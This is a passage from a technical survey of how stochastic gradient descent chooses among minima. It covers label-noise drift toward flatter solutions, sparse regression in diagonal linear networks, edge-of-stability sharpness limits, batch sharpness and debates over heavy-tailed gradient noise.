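SGD moves across the curve much faster than along it. After a disturbance, it returns to the curve in about 6 steps near (4, ¼) and about 50 near (1, 1). Halving the learning rate doubles these return times but quadruples the number of steps in the table.

The curve also has a second branch, where both weights are negative, and the drift cannot cross between the branches. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Learning the identity*, where they trained a version of the model on a stream of noisy examples with η = 0.01 and b = 1. Every run fell quickly onto the curve, then drifted slowly to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on its starting point.

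### From a local result to a limiting equation

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) identified this effect of label noise in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They proved that if SGD starts near a perfect fit where moving along the surface can lower Tr H to first order, it travels a distance of order η^0.4 in η^(−1.6) steps, which matches a speed of η² per step. Because this distance goes to zero with η, the theorem describes the direction in which SGD leaves a minimum but not where it ends up.

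Their experiments followed the drift for longer. They fitted a two-layer network to 12 points in the plane, using ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Without label noise, the fitted curve depended strongly on the random start. With label noise, the runs ended at simple curves, close to straight between neighbouring points. The training loss fell almost to zero early on, and the curve became shorter only much later. Blanc and colleagues found no such effect in ReLU networks with a single trainable layer. If a network trains only its output layer, its output is linear in the weights, so the curvature is the same at every minimum and the drift cannot lower it.

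By repeating a local analysis from a sequence of reference points, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a global result. If label-noise SGD starts near a perfect fit, it comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ηδ²/b)R, with R = −(1/(2η)) Tr log(I − ηH/2),

where I is the identity matrix. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially as η shrinks. For small η, R is approximately ¼ Tr H, as in the gutter. At larger learning rates it penalises the largest eigenvalues more heavily. An eigenvalue of 1/η adds 39% more to R than to ¼ Tr H, and an eigenvalue of 1.9/η adds about three times as much. The theorem requires every eigenvalue to stay below 2/η.

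Li, Wang and Arora describe the whole path along the surface in the limit of small η. Let Φ(w) be the minimum that gradient flow reaches from the weights w. Moving along gradient flow leaves Φ unchanged, so following Φ(w) instead of w removes the fast movement towards the surface and keeps the slow movement along it. If each step takes η² units of time, Itô's formula leads to the equation

dY = P(Y)Σ(Y)^(1/2) dW + ½ ∑ᵢⱼ Σᵢⱼ(Y) ∂ᵢ∂ⱼΦ(Y) dt,

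where Y is a point on the surface and P projects onto the directions along it. The first term is the noise along the surface. The second contains the drift caused by noise across it, and a correction that keeps Y on the surface. Label noise has no component along the surface, so the equation then becomes deterministic:

dY = −(δ²/(4b)) P(Y)∇Tr H(Y) dt.

The theorem holds for any noise covariance that varies smoothly enough, but it makes several assumptions about the loss:

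- The loss has three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The minima form a smooth surface, and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it.
- Gradient flow from any nearby point ends on the surface.
- The solution of the limiting equation never leaves this neighbourhood.

Under these conditions, the distribution of the weights after T/η² steps converges to that of Y(T) as η goes to zero. This is compatible with the earlier result that SGD converges to gradient flow in the same limit, because that result covers T/η steps and the drift becomes visible only over a run 1/η times as long.

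In the equation for label noise, the drift's total effect over k steps also depends on the batch size b, through η²δ²k/b. For a fixed number of passes through the data, k is proportional to 1/b, so this quantity is proportional to (η/b)². For 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1 and δ = 1, it is 0.77 at b = 256 and 0.002 at b = 5,000. Small-batch training with label noise could therefore drift a long way, while large-batch training would barely move. This matches the direction of the large-batch effect that Keskar and colleagues found and requires no escape over a barrier, but they did not add label noise.

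According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, follows the same equation for its slow drift as plain SGD. Adam also takes about 1/η steps to reach the surface and then drifts along it for about 1/η² steps, but it lowers a different measure of sharpness from SGD.

### Sparse regression

In one simple model, the drift provably improves the solution, though a flatter minimum is not necessarily better in general. A diagonal linear network is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. With d coefficients and n < d examples, infinitely many choices of β fit the data exactly. If the inputs are all +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all coefficients. For a given βⱼ, the term uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when the two weights have equal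 size, and it then equals 2|βⱼ|. Label noise therefore drives SGD towards the perfect fit with the smallest sum of |βⱼ|. Statisticians have long used this criterion to find sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

Li, Wang and Arora prove that label-noise SGD recovers the true coefficients from almost any starting point. If only r of the d coefficients are nonzero, a number of examples proportional to r ln d is enough, provided the learning rate η is small enough and the run lasts about 1/η² steps. Their proof writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares, which amounts to rotating and rescaling the weights.

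Gradient descent without noise does far worse when it starts from very large weights. The weights then hardly move relative to their size, so the network behaves like an ordinary linear model, and its expected squared error is at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true coefficient vector. With d = 10,000 and r = 10, r ln d is about 92, while gradient descent with n = 1,000 examples still has an expected squared error of at least 90% of that squared length.

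*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved an earlier theorem for a similar model with coefficients vⱼ². The theorem requires about r² examples, strong label noise and a learning rate that falls in stages. The paper's analysis also suggests a second reason why label noise helps, unrelated to curvature. If a weight v changes at each step to (1 + η)v or (1 − η)v with equal probability, its mean stays constant, but its logarithm falls by about η²/2 per step on average. At η = 0.1, its typical value after 1,000 steps is below 1% of where it started. The noise weakens as the weight shrinks, so the weight gets trapped near zero.

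Noise of constant strength does not trap the weights in this way. HaoChen and colleagues prove that if all the true coefficients are zero and n is at most d/3, the Gibbs density for this model usually has an infinite integral, so the weights never settle into a stationary distribution. The true solution is the flattest, but there are so many slightly sharper ones that together they outweigh it. They found a similar contrast when they trained VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding Gaussian noise improved the result by around 2%, even with its strength tuned, while label noise improved it by around 15% and matched small-batch training.

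### Ordinary batch noise

Label noise persists throughout training, but batch noise vanishes once the model fits the data perfectly. With batch noise alone, g in the formula for the imbalance is zero for every batch at that point, so u² − v² stops changing and the drift ends.

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can move a real network away from a solution that generalizes poorly. They started ResNet18 from two solutions with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but test accuracies of 76% and 48%. They obtained the second by training on random labels first, as Liu and colleagues had done. They then ran SGD with b = 256 and changed labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose, matching ordinary SGD from a random start in the first case and coming within 1% of it in the second. This fits the theory, but changing labels also changes the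 average loss, which is now lowest when the network is less than fully confident in the training labels. The drift may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

Batch noise can still influence the solution while the loss is falling. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) calculate this influence for squared loss without label noise in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient has an imbalance uⱼ² − vⱼ². Gradient flow keeps this imbalance constant, while SGD shrinks it at every step until the errors reach zero.

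They start with uⱼ = 2s and vⱼ = 0, so that all the coefficients are zero and s sets the scale of the weights. From a small s, gradient flow approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. From a large s, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of squares, which usually spreads the signal over many coefficients. Their model of SGD is an SDE whose noise covariance is proportional to the loss. They prove that for a small enough learning rate, with high probability, this process ends at the fit that gradient flow would have reached from the smaller scales

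sⱼ = s · exp(−2ηqⱼ ∫ L dt),

where qⱼ is the mean square of input j and L is a quarter of the mean squared error. The integral covers the whole run, so a loss that falls more slowly leads to a sparser solution.

The exponent follows from the formula for the imbalance. The derivative of the batch loss with respect to βⱼ is the current error times input j, and its square averages about 4qⱼL. SGD takes dt/η steps in time dt, so the logarithm of the imbalance falls by about 4ηqⱼL dt. The imbalance starts at 4s², and taking its square root halves the exponent.

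Pesme and colleagues tested the prediction with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero. SGD generalised better than gradient descent from the same start. They then calculated the scales sⱼ from the SGD run and restarted gradient descent from those scales. It converged to nearly the same solution as SGD. The restart is more direct evidence for the mechanism than a comparison of test errors, because it checks which solution SGD reached. The noise here acts on the way to the surface, and the drift stops once the errors reach zero.

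Similar effects occur in related models. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work on linear networks with full weight matrices, where the noisy flow appears to depend less on its starting point than gradient flow does and is further biased toward simple solutions. At large learning rates, the steps themselves add a bias. *Mind the Drift* (2026) separates this bias from the shrinking imbalance in diagonal linear networks and shows that it shifts the preferred solution in a particular direction. For small steps, the bias is third order in the step size, while the imbalance shrinks at second order.

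### Symmetry and the choice of solution

The minima in these models are connected because rescaling one layer and undoing the change in the next leaves the loss on every batch unchanged. This symmetry means that the gradient on any batch has no component along the rescaling direction, and that gradient flow conserves u² − v². SGD does not conserve this quantity because its steps are finite and noisy.

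Aladrah and colleagues use this to design a preference for particular solutions. On the lines where u² = v², the volume of weight space that produces an output w is proportional to 1/|w|, which they interpret as a preference for outputs near zero. They then replace uv with a cubic function of u and v that concentrates the volume at outputs of +1 and −1. In a test with 1,770 unknown couplings, each +1 or −1, and only 1,062 measurements, SGD with added target noise recovered all of the couplings almost exactly. A linear model with a tuned penalty did as well, while one without a penalty was off by about 0.5 per coupling. The shrinking of u² − v² is exact, but the volume argument also assumes that the output changes much faster than u² − v² does.

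*On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise* (Menon, Stromme and Vacher, 2026) shows that, for symmetries that preserve distances, removing the component of the noise along the symmetry can be enough to cause a drift. For example, if a loss on the plane depends only on the distance from the origin, the symmetry is rotation. Ordinary Brownian noise tends to push a point outwards, because a step along the tangent to a circle always ends outside it. Noise that acts only towards or away from the origin doesn't have this tendency, so it adds an inward drift compared with ordinary noise. In general, the drift lowers the logarithm of the volume of the set of points that the symmetry connects.

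None of these mechanisms selects for flatness itself. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) argues that SGD with a small learning rate selects the minima with the weakest gradient noise. The paper takes the corrected loss of the order-2 equation and replaces the full gradient with the batch gradient. The average of (η/4)|g|², where g is now the whole batch gradient, is (η/4)(|∇L|² + Tr Σ), and at a minimum only the Tr Σ term remains. When label noise has the same variance in every output, Σ is proportional to H, so the minima with the weakest noise are also those with the lowest Hessian trace, but this no longer holds when the variances are unequal.

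Arditi and colleagues analyse a case where the difference is easy to calculate. A two-layer linear network learns to reproduce its input, so the second layer must undo the first. Suppose there are two outputs, and the first layer multiplies input i by aᵢ and the second divides by it. The trace of the Hessian is proportional to the sum of aᵢ² + 1/aᵢ², and is smallest when both factors are 1. If the label noise in output i has variance λᵢ and these variances average 1, the gradient noise is proportional to the sum of aᵢ² + λᵢ/aᵢ², and is weakest when each aᵢ is the fourth root of λᵢ. With variances of 1.98 and 0.02, the gradient noise is weakest when the factors are about 1.19 and 0.38, where the trace is 2.3 times its minimum. The trace at the point of weakest noise grows without limit as the smaller variance goes to zero.

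The solutions that Arditi and colleagues found with SGD closely matched such predictions. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in several kinds of nonlinear network, including transformers. The trace of the Hessian at the end of training was larger when the label noise was more unequal. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the trace stopped rising, so the batch noise was causing the increase.

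However, SGD does not always move towards the minimum with the smallest Tr Σ, and Arditi and colleagues do not prove that it converges there. If the noise has the same variance in every direction and at every point, Tr Σ is the same at every minimum, but the limiting equation of Li, Wang and Arora still contains a drift towards flatter minima. In other cases, SGD may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary batch noise drives SGD around a closed loop of minima forever.

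## The finite-step view: the learning rate limits how sharp a minimum can be

The drift theorem of Damian, Ma and Lee holds only while every Hessian eigenvalue stays below 2/η, but at practical learning rates the largest eigenvalue often reaches that value during training. If the curvature of a valley exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weights farther from it than before, so they cannot settle there. In the finite-step view, the learning rate therefore selects minima by excluding those that are too sharp, even without noise. This effect disappears in the continuous-time limit, because gradient flow slows down as it nears the bottom and never overshoots.

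### Overshooting in a quadratic valley

With one weight x and the loss ½hx², a step of gradient descent gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) xₖ.

If the curvature h is below 1/η, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If h is between 1/η and 2/η, the weight crosses the minimum at every step but still gets closer. If h is above 2/η, the weight moves farther away at every step. With many weights, the same holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the iteration diverge.

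*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic loss that has eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in the sharp direction by −0.8, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the displacement is 38 times its initial size.

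In the two-weight network with minima along uv = 1, the sharpness at a minimum is u² + v². At η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 20, which rules out the minimum at (10, 0.1). At η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so if both weights are positive, each must lie between about 0.52 and 1.93.

### Penalties on the gradient

A differential equation can include part of the finite-step effect if the loss is modified. The drift of the order-2 SDE uses the modified loss L + (η/4)|∇L|², which Barrett and Dherin also derived, according to *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026). The extra term penalises large gradients, an effect known as implicit gradient regularisation.

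Smith and colleagues extended this analysis to SGD in 2021. The penalty then acts on the norms of the batch gradients, with strength proportional to η/b, according to the summary in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026). Xu and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in the drift view. The noise part of the penalty, (η/4) Tr Σ, is smaller at weights where the individual gradients are more alike. Every gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so this penalty is the same for every perfect fit and can only influence the path towards them.

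The modified loss is also accurate only for small ηh. On the quadratic, it changes the drift from −hx to −h(1 + ηh/2)x. The table compares the factors by which the displacement x is multiplied in one step, or over the corresponding time η.

| ηh | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
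| 2 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The modified loss removes most of gradient flow's error at ηh = 0.5, but at ηh = 2.5 it predicts almost immediate convergence, whereas gradient descent diverges.

### Full-batch training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training usually runs close to ηh = 2. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run, which they call progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, it rose to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. Training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods, with many short increases, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They named this regime the edge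 of stability.

Lowering the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped near the new limit. The learning rate had therefore been limiting the sharpness.

They saw the same behaviour in eleven network designs on the CIFAR-10 subset, with both squared loss and cross-entropy (the −log p loss), and in a transformer trained on text. For a VGG network with batch normalisation on the full CIFAR-10 data, the sharpness along gradient flow rose from about 6 to 2,228. Training this network with a learning rate small enough to stay below the edge throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at η = 0.16 took 329.

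With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training as the network becomes confident in its predictions. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide networks and on easy tasks, and the limit has no effect if the sharpness never reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues do not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

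In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) had earlier measured how closely the final sharpness can follow the limit. They trained two networks by full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 images each, using squared loss and five random starts per setting.

| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
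| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Stability explains why no sharpness value exceeds the limit, but not why most are so close to it. Training with larger learning rates reaches flatter minima, so such minima exist. Wu and colleagues suspected that sharp minima are more common. Cohen and colleagues attribute the closeness to progressive sharpening, in which sharpness rises during training until it reaches the limit.

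The oscillation itself keeps training from diverging. Liao and colleagues credit Damian, Nichani and Lee with showing that it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness λ, as noise across the gutter does in the drift view. When λ exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows and pushes harder until λ falls below 2/η, and then the oscillation shrinks.

### Stability when batches differ

With batches, the curvature changes from step to step. Consider a perfect fit with one weight, where example i has the loss ½hᵢx². If h is the mean of the curvatures hᵢ and s their standard deviation, a step of SGD with b = 1 multiplies x by 1 − ηhᵢ, so the mean of x² over many runs changes by the factor

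(1 − ηh)² + η²s².

For larger batches of independent draws, s² becomes s²/b. Wu and colleagues call the minimum linearly stable if the mean square does not grow without bound, which requires

h ≤ 2/(η(1 + κ/b)), with κ = s²/h².

The more the examples differ in curvature, and the smaller the batch, the lower the limit.

Their example uses two functions, min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}. The average of the two has minima at 0 and 1, both with curvature 2. At x = 0 each function has curvature 2, but at x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper gives half these values, but its functions and its value of s, 1.8, imply the curvatures given here.) With η = 0.7, gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by −0.4 and converges. SGD multiplies a small displacement from x = 1 by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which function it draws, and the mean square displacement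 grows by 75% per step. A typical run that starts 10⁻⁵ from this minimum leaves the basin in about 60 steps.

In this example, SGD can leave a minimum that fits the data perfectly, even though the gradient noise is zero there. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum, so the displacement grows exponentially and SGD escapes far sooner than it would by climbing a barrier with weak noise.

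With many weights, Wu and colleagues replace s by the non-uniformity, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of

(1/n) ∑ᵢ Hᵢ² − H²,

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i. Their stability condition implies two simpler limits: the sharpness is at most 2/η and, for b much smaller than n, the non-uniformity is at most about √b/η. Raising η tightens both limits, but reducing b tightens only the one on non-uniformity. The ratio η/b therefore does not determine which minima are stable.

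To test this, they first trained a network with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, on Fashion-MNIST images that included 200 with random labels. The network reached a solution with sharpness 19.9 and non-uniformity 51.7. They then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. At b = 4 the non-uniformity limit is 20, and SGD left the solution within a few steps. At b = 100 the limit is 100, and SGD stayed. Both results fit the theory, and the speed of the escape is hard to explain by Brownian motion over a barrier.

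The condition alone does not explain why SGD finds flat minima, because a sharp minimum with low non-uniformity would also be stable. But non-uniformity and sharpness were roughly proportional across the networks trained in the experiments, so limiting one also limited the other.

Later theory bounds the curvature itself. For squared loss, *The Alignment Property of SGD Noise and How It Helps Select Flat Minima* (2022) proves that at a linearly stable minimum that fits the training data perfectly, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian H is at most of order √b/η, where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. For b = 1, *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also bounds the trace, deriving Tr H ≤ 2/η.

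An extreme case shows why the trace matters. Suppose the n output gradients ∇fᵢ are perpendicular and all have squared length T. With squared loss, the Hessian has n eigenvalues of T/n, so its trace is T. A step on one example multiplies the displacement along that example's gradient by 1 − ηT and leaves the other directions unchanged. Stability therefore requires T ≤ 2/η, which limits the sharpness, T/n, to 2/(nη). For batches of b distinct examples, the limit is 2b/(nη). With n = 50,000 and b = 256, this is about 200 times lower than gradient descent's limit of 2/η.

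The difference is much smaller when the examples have similar curvature. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, proved that SGD with batch size b has the same stability threshold as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability of about 1/b and a full-gradient step otherwise. They conclude that reducing the batch size can only lower the threshold, and that the threshold can be very close to gradient descent's even at moderate batch sizes.

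A typical run can stay near a minimum even when the mean square displacement grows. Suppose two examples have curvatures 0.9 and 2.5, and η = 1. SGD multiplies the displacement by 0.1 or −1.5 with equal probability. The mean square grows by 13% per step because a few runs keep drawing the second example, but a typical displacement shrinks to 39% of its size at each step. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses the sign of a growth exponent as the criterion, which for one weight is the average of log|1 − ηhᵢ|. According to Schmid and Murray, when batches differ only slightly, the threshold given by this criterion is about as far above 2/η as the mean-square threshold is below it, and where SGD settles between the two is still an open question.

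### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss does not settle at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore looked for another quantity that does. They define batch sharpness as

E[gᵀH_B g] / E|g|²,

where g is the gradient of a random batch B, H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the same batch, and E averages over batches. It measures the curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own batch.

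The threshold 2/η follows from a Taylor expansion. A step changes the loss on its own batch by about −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀH_B g, where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of that loss. On average, this change is negative if batch sharpness is below 2/η and positive if it is above. If batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η, the mean squared batch gradient provably grows exponentially in a local quadratic model.

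In their experiments, batch sharpness rose during training and then stayed near 2/η at every batch size. The networks were a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Further tests used 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and the SVHN house numbers. The sharpness of the full loss stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, and smaller batches made that level lower. This matches Keskar and colleagues' finding that smaller batches reach flatter minima, and it does not require SGD to cross barriers.

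A ratio close to 2/η does not prove that training has reached a stability limit. If H replaces H_B and |∇L|² replaces E|g|², the ratio is about 2/η whenever SGD fluctuates steadily around a minimum. In the earlier two-example case with L = x², it is exactly 2/η for every η below 1, provided the numerator and denominator are each averaged over the fluctuations. Batch sharpness in that case is always 2, because both examples have curvature 2.

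To tell the two situations apart, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings during training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size caused a "catapult", a spike in the loss that moved the weights to a flatter region, but the same changes earlier in training did not. Lowering the learning rate or raising the batch size made progressive sharpening resume. After a cut in the learning rate, however, the full-loss sharpness ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller rate from the beginning, so its final level depends on the training history as well as on the final settings.

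The experiments covered only image classification, mainly with squared loss, fixed learning rates and no momentum. The paper does not fully explain why batch sharpness settles at 2/η, or give a formula for the full-loss sharpness. In the experiments, the gap between the full-loss sharpness and 2/η did not follow a power law in the batch size.

Momentum changes the level at which batch sharpness settles. With momentum μ, each step adds μ times the previous step to the new gradient step. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − μ)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + μ)/η for large ones. At μ = 0.9 these levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a 19-fold difference. They explain the small-batch level by the effective learning rate η/(1 − μ), since each gradient continues to influence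 later steps. Plain SGD with that learning rate reached about the same sharpness, though its weights followed a different path.

They define batch sharpness slightly differently, averaging the ratio gᵀH_B g/|g|² over batches instead of averaging the numerator and denominator separately. They don't prove that it is a stability criterion for SGD with momentum. When they trained on 8,000 images, a "small" batch had at most 16 images, and much ordinary training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two regimes.

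### The stochastic sharpness gap

Liao and colleagues calculate how far below 2/η the full-loss sharpness λ should settle. Their formula has three ingredients besides the learning rate:

- r = −∇L·∇λ, the rate at which progressive sharpening raises λ;
- c, the squared length of the part of ∇λ perpendicular to the sharpest direction, which measures how strongly the oscillation lowers λ;
- σₑ² = eᵀΣe, the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction e.

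Let x be the displacement along e, and write λ = 2/η + y. A step changes x to −(1 + ηy)x minus η times the noise in that direction. It changes λ by η(r − ½cx²) on average. For λ to stay constant, the mean of x² must be 2r/c. For the mean of x² to stay constant too, the decay per step, about −2ηy · 2r/c, must balance the added noise η²σₑ². Solving for y gives

λ ≈ 2/η − ηcσₑ²/(4r).

In full-batch training, only instability can sustain the oscillation, so λ has to reach 2/η. With mini-batches, noise supplies part of the oscillation, so progressive sharpening stops at a lower λ. Since σₑ² is proportional to 1/b, the gap between λ and 2/η should double when the batch size is halved.

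They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so that 2/η = 200. For a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 at b = 1,000 and 190.8 at b = 50. For a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 at b = 50. In the fully connected network, the gap to the full-batch value varied as b^(−1.27), somewhat more steeply than the predicted 1/b. The results support the predicted trend better than the absolute values the formula gives, which are sensitive to how r is measured.

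The derivation assumes that r and c stay constant, that only one eigenvalue is close to the limit, and that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated. It also treats the noise as added to the gradient and ignores differences in curvature between batches, which lower the stability threshold. Schmid and Murray object that a formula based only on the sharpest direction is incomplete, because batch noise also spreads the weights in other directions that affect λ.

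### Equations for the mean and covariance

Schmid and Murray describe many SGD runs together by the mean m and covariance C of their weights. Starting from the discrete update, they keep terms up to first order in η without assuming that ηh is small. The mean satisfies

D m = −∇( L(m) + ½ Tr(C H(m)) ),

where the gradient treats C as fixed and D stands for d/dt + (η/2) d²/dt². Applied to m, D approximates the change over one step divided by η. The mean thus descends a loss with an added penalty on curvature, weighted by the spread of the runs. In the gutter of the drift view, the penalty is ½hV, where V is the variance across the gutter.

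The covariance satisfies

D C = −(CH + HC) + η E[H_B C H_B] + ηΣ,

apart from a term that couples the gradient noise to third derivatives of the loss. The first term pulls the runs together, the last spreads them apart, and the middle term represents overshooting. With one weight and no batch noise, the right side is (ηh² − 2h)C, which becomes positive when h exceeds 2/η. The variance then grows, and with it the pressure to move to a flatter region. In full-batch training, the two equations have a stationary point at λ = 2/η, where the variance along the sharpest direction is about 2r/c, as in the calculation of Liao and colleagues.

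For one weight at a perfect fit, the mean square grows at the rate

−2h + ηh² + ηs²/b.

The order-1 SDE can reproduce the last term if its noise covariance varies with the weights, but it lacks ηh². The order-2 SDE changes the drift and produces −ηh², which has the wrong sign. At the minimum x = 1 in the example of Wu and colleagues, the exact rate is about +1.1, so SGD leaves the minimum. The two equations give −1.7 and −4.5, so both wrongly predict that SGD settles there.

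The same error affects fluctuations around a minimum when the noise is constant. In the two-example case with L = x², the exact stationary variance is η/(1 − η), which Schmid and Murray's equation reproduces. The order-1 SDE gives η and the order-2 SDE gives η/(1 + η). At η = 0.5, the exact variance is 1, but the order-1 SDE gives 0.5 and the order-2 SDE gives 0.33. At η = 1, where the curvature equals 2/η, the variance of SGD grows without limit, but both SDEs still predict a finite variance.

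Schmid and Murray closed the pair of equations by assuming that the weights are approximately Gaussian across runs and neglecting their third and higher cumulants, which measure skewness and other departures from a Gaussian. They tested the equations on a two-layer linear network with eight weights and on a small network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. In the digit network, the equations predicted the mean path over 200 steps to within the sampling error of 256 runs. Leaving out C made the prediction worse, especially with small batches. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured variance at low and intermediate noise.

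The Gaussian assumption fails when batches are small or learning rates are large. In those cases, the equations overestimated the peaks of the covariance in the linear network, and the error grew with the third moment of the weights. In the digit network, the error grew as the distribution of losses across runs became more heavy-tailed. If the tails of the weight distribution are heavy enough, its variance is infinite and C does not exist.

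A single mean and covariance also cannot describe runs that settle in different minima. In a one-weight example with a sharp minimum and a broad one, the equations correctly predict that gradient descent with a large learning rate leaves the sharp minimum. But the predicted variance then diverges, and Schmid and Murray have to restart the calculation from simulated runs to follow the weight to the broad minimum.

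## Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

The Lévy view requires gradient noise that behaves like a stable distribution with α well below 2, at least over the range of noise sizes that occur in training. Researchers disagree about whether real networks produce such noise. On similar networks, some have measured α near 1 and others have found nearly Gaussian distributions. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the sample contains the noise in many weights or in one weight over many batches.

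### Pooling the noise of all weights

Şimşekli and colleagues used an estimator based on how stable distributions add up. The sum of K₁ independent draws with tail index α has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by K₁^(1/α). On average, the logarithm of the sum's size therefore exceeds that of a single draw by (log K₁)/α. The estimator takes a list of values Xᵢ, divides it into blocks of K₁ values, and adds up each block to get a sum Yⱼ. Then

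1/α̂ = (mean of log|Yⱼ| − mean of log|Xᵢ|) / log K₁.

With Gaussian draws, the sum of 100 draws is typically 10 times as large as a single draw, which gives 1/α̂ = ½ and α̂ = 2. With Cauchy draws, the sum is typically 100 times as large, so α̂ = 1. In a test on simulated stable draws, the estimator recovered α accurately over a wide range of values.

Şimşekli and colleagues applied the estimator to a network by splitting the training set into n/b separate batches at every 100th step. They computed the noise of each batch at the current weights and joined these vectors into one list of pn/b numbers. The block length K₁ was about the square root of the list's length. For a network with a million weights, 50,000 examples and b = 500, the list has 100 million entries and each block has 10,000. A block contains the noise in 10,000 different weights for a single batch, so the estimator never compares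 the noise in one weight across batches.

For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the estimates were between 1.1 and 1.2 regardless of network size. On MNIST they fell as the networks grew. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was large enough to perform reasonably well. Batch size had almost no effect. Şimşekli and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that large batches make the noise Gaussian.

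### How Gaussian noise can give a low tail index

Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes the same noise distribution for every weight. If the noise in some weights is much stronger than in others, the pooled list can look heavy-tailed even when the noise in each weight is Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, prove that the estimator can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

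Suppose the noise in every weight is Gaussian and independent of the rest, with standard deviation 1 in half of the weights and 0.001 in the other half. The noise summed over a block of 1,000 weights, 500 of each kind, has a standard deviation of about √500 ≈ 22.4, whose logarithm is 3.11. For single values, the logarithm of the standard deviation is 0 in half the cases and −6.91 in the other half, so it averages −3.45. The difference is 6.56. Dividing by log 1,000 = 6.91 gives 1/α̂ = 0.95, so α̂ = 1.05, although nothing in the example is heavy-tailed. The estimate is low because the weak noise greatly lowers the average logarithm of the single values but hardly affects the sums.

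Correlations between weights have a similar effect, because correlated values cancel less in a sum. The table gives estimates for Gaussian noise with different block lengths, calculated from the expected logarithms.

| Gaussian noise within each block | Blocks of 100 | Blocks of 1,000 | Blocks of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
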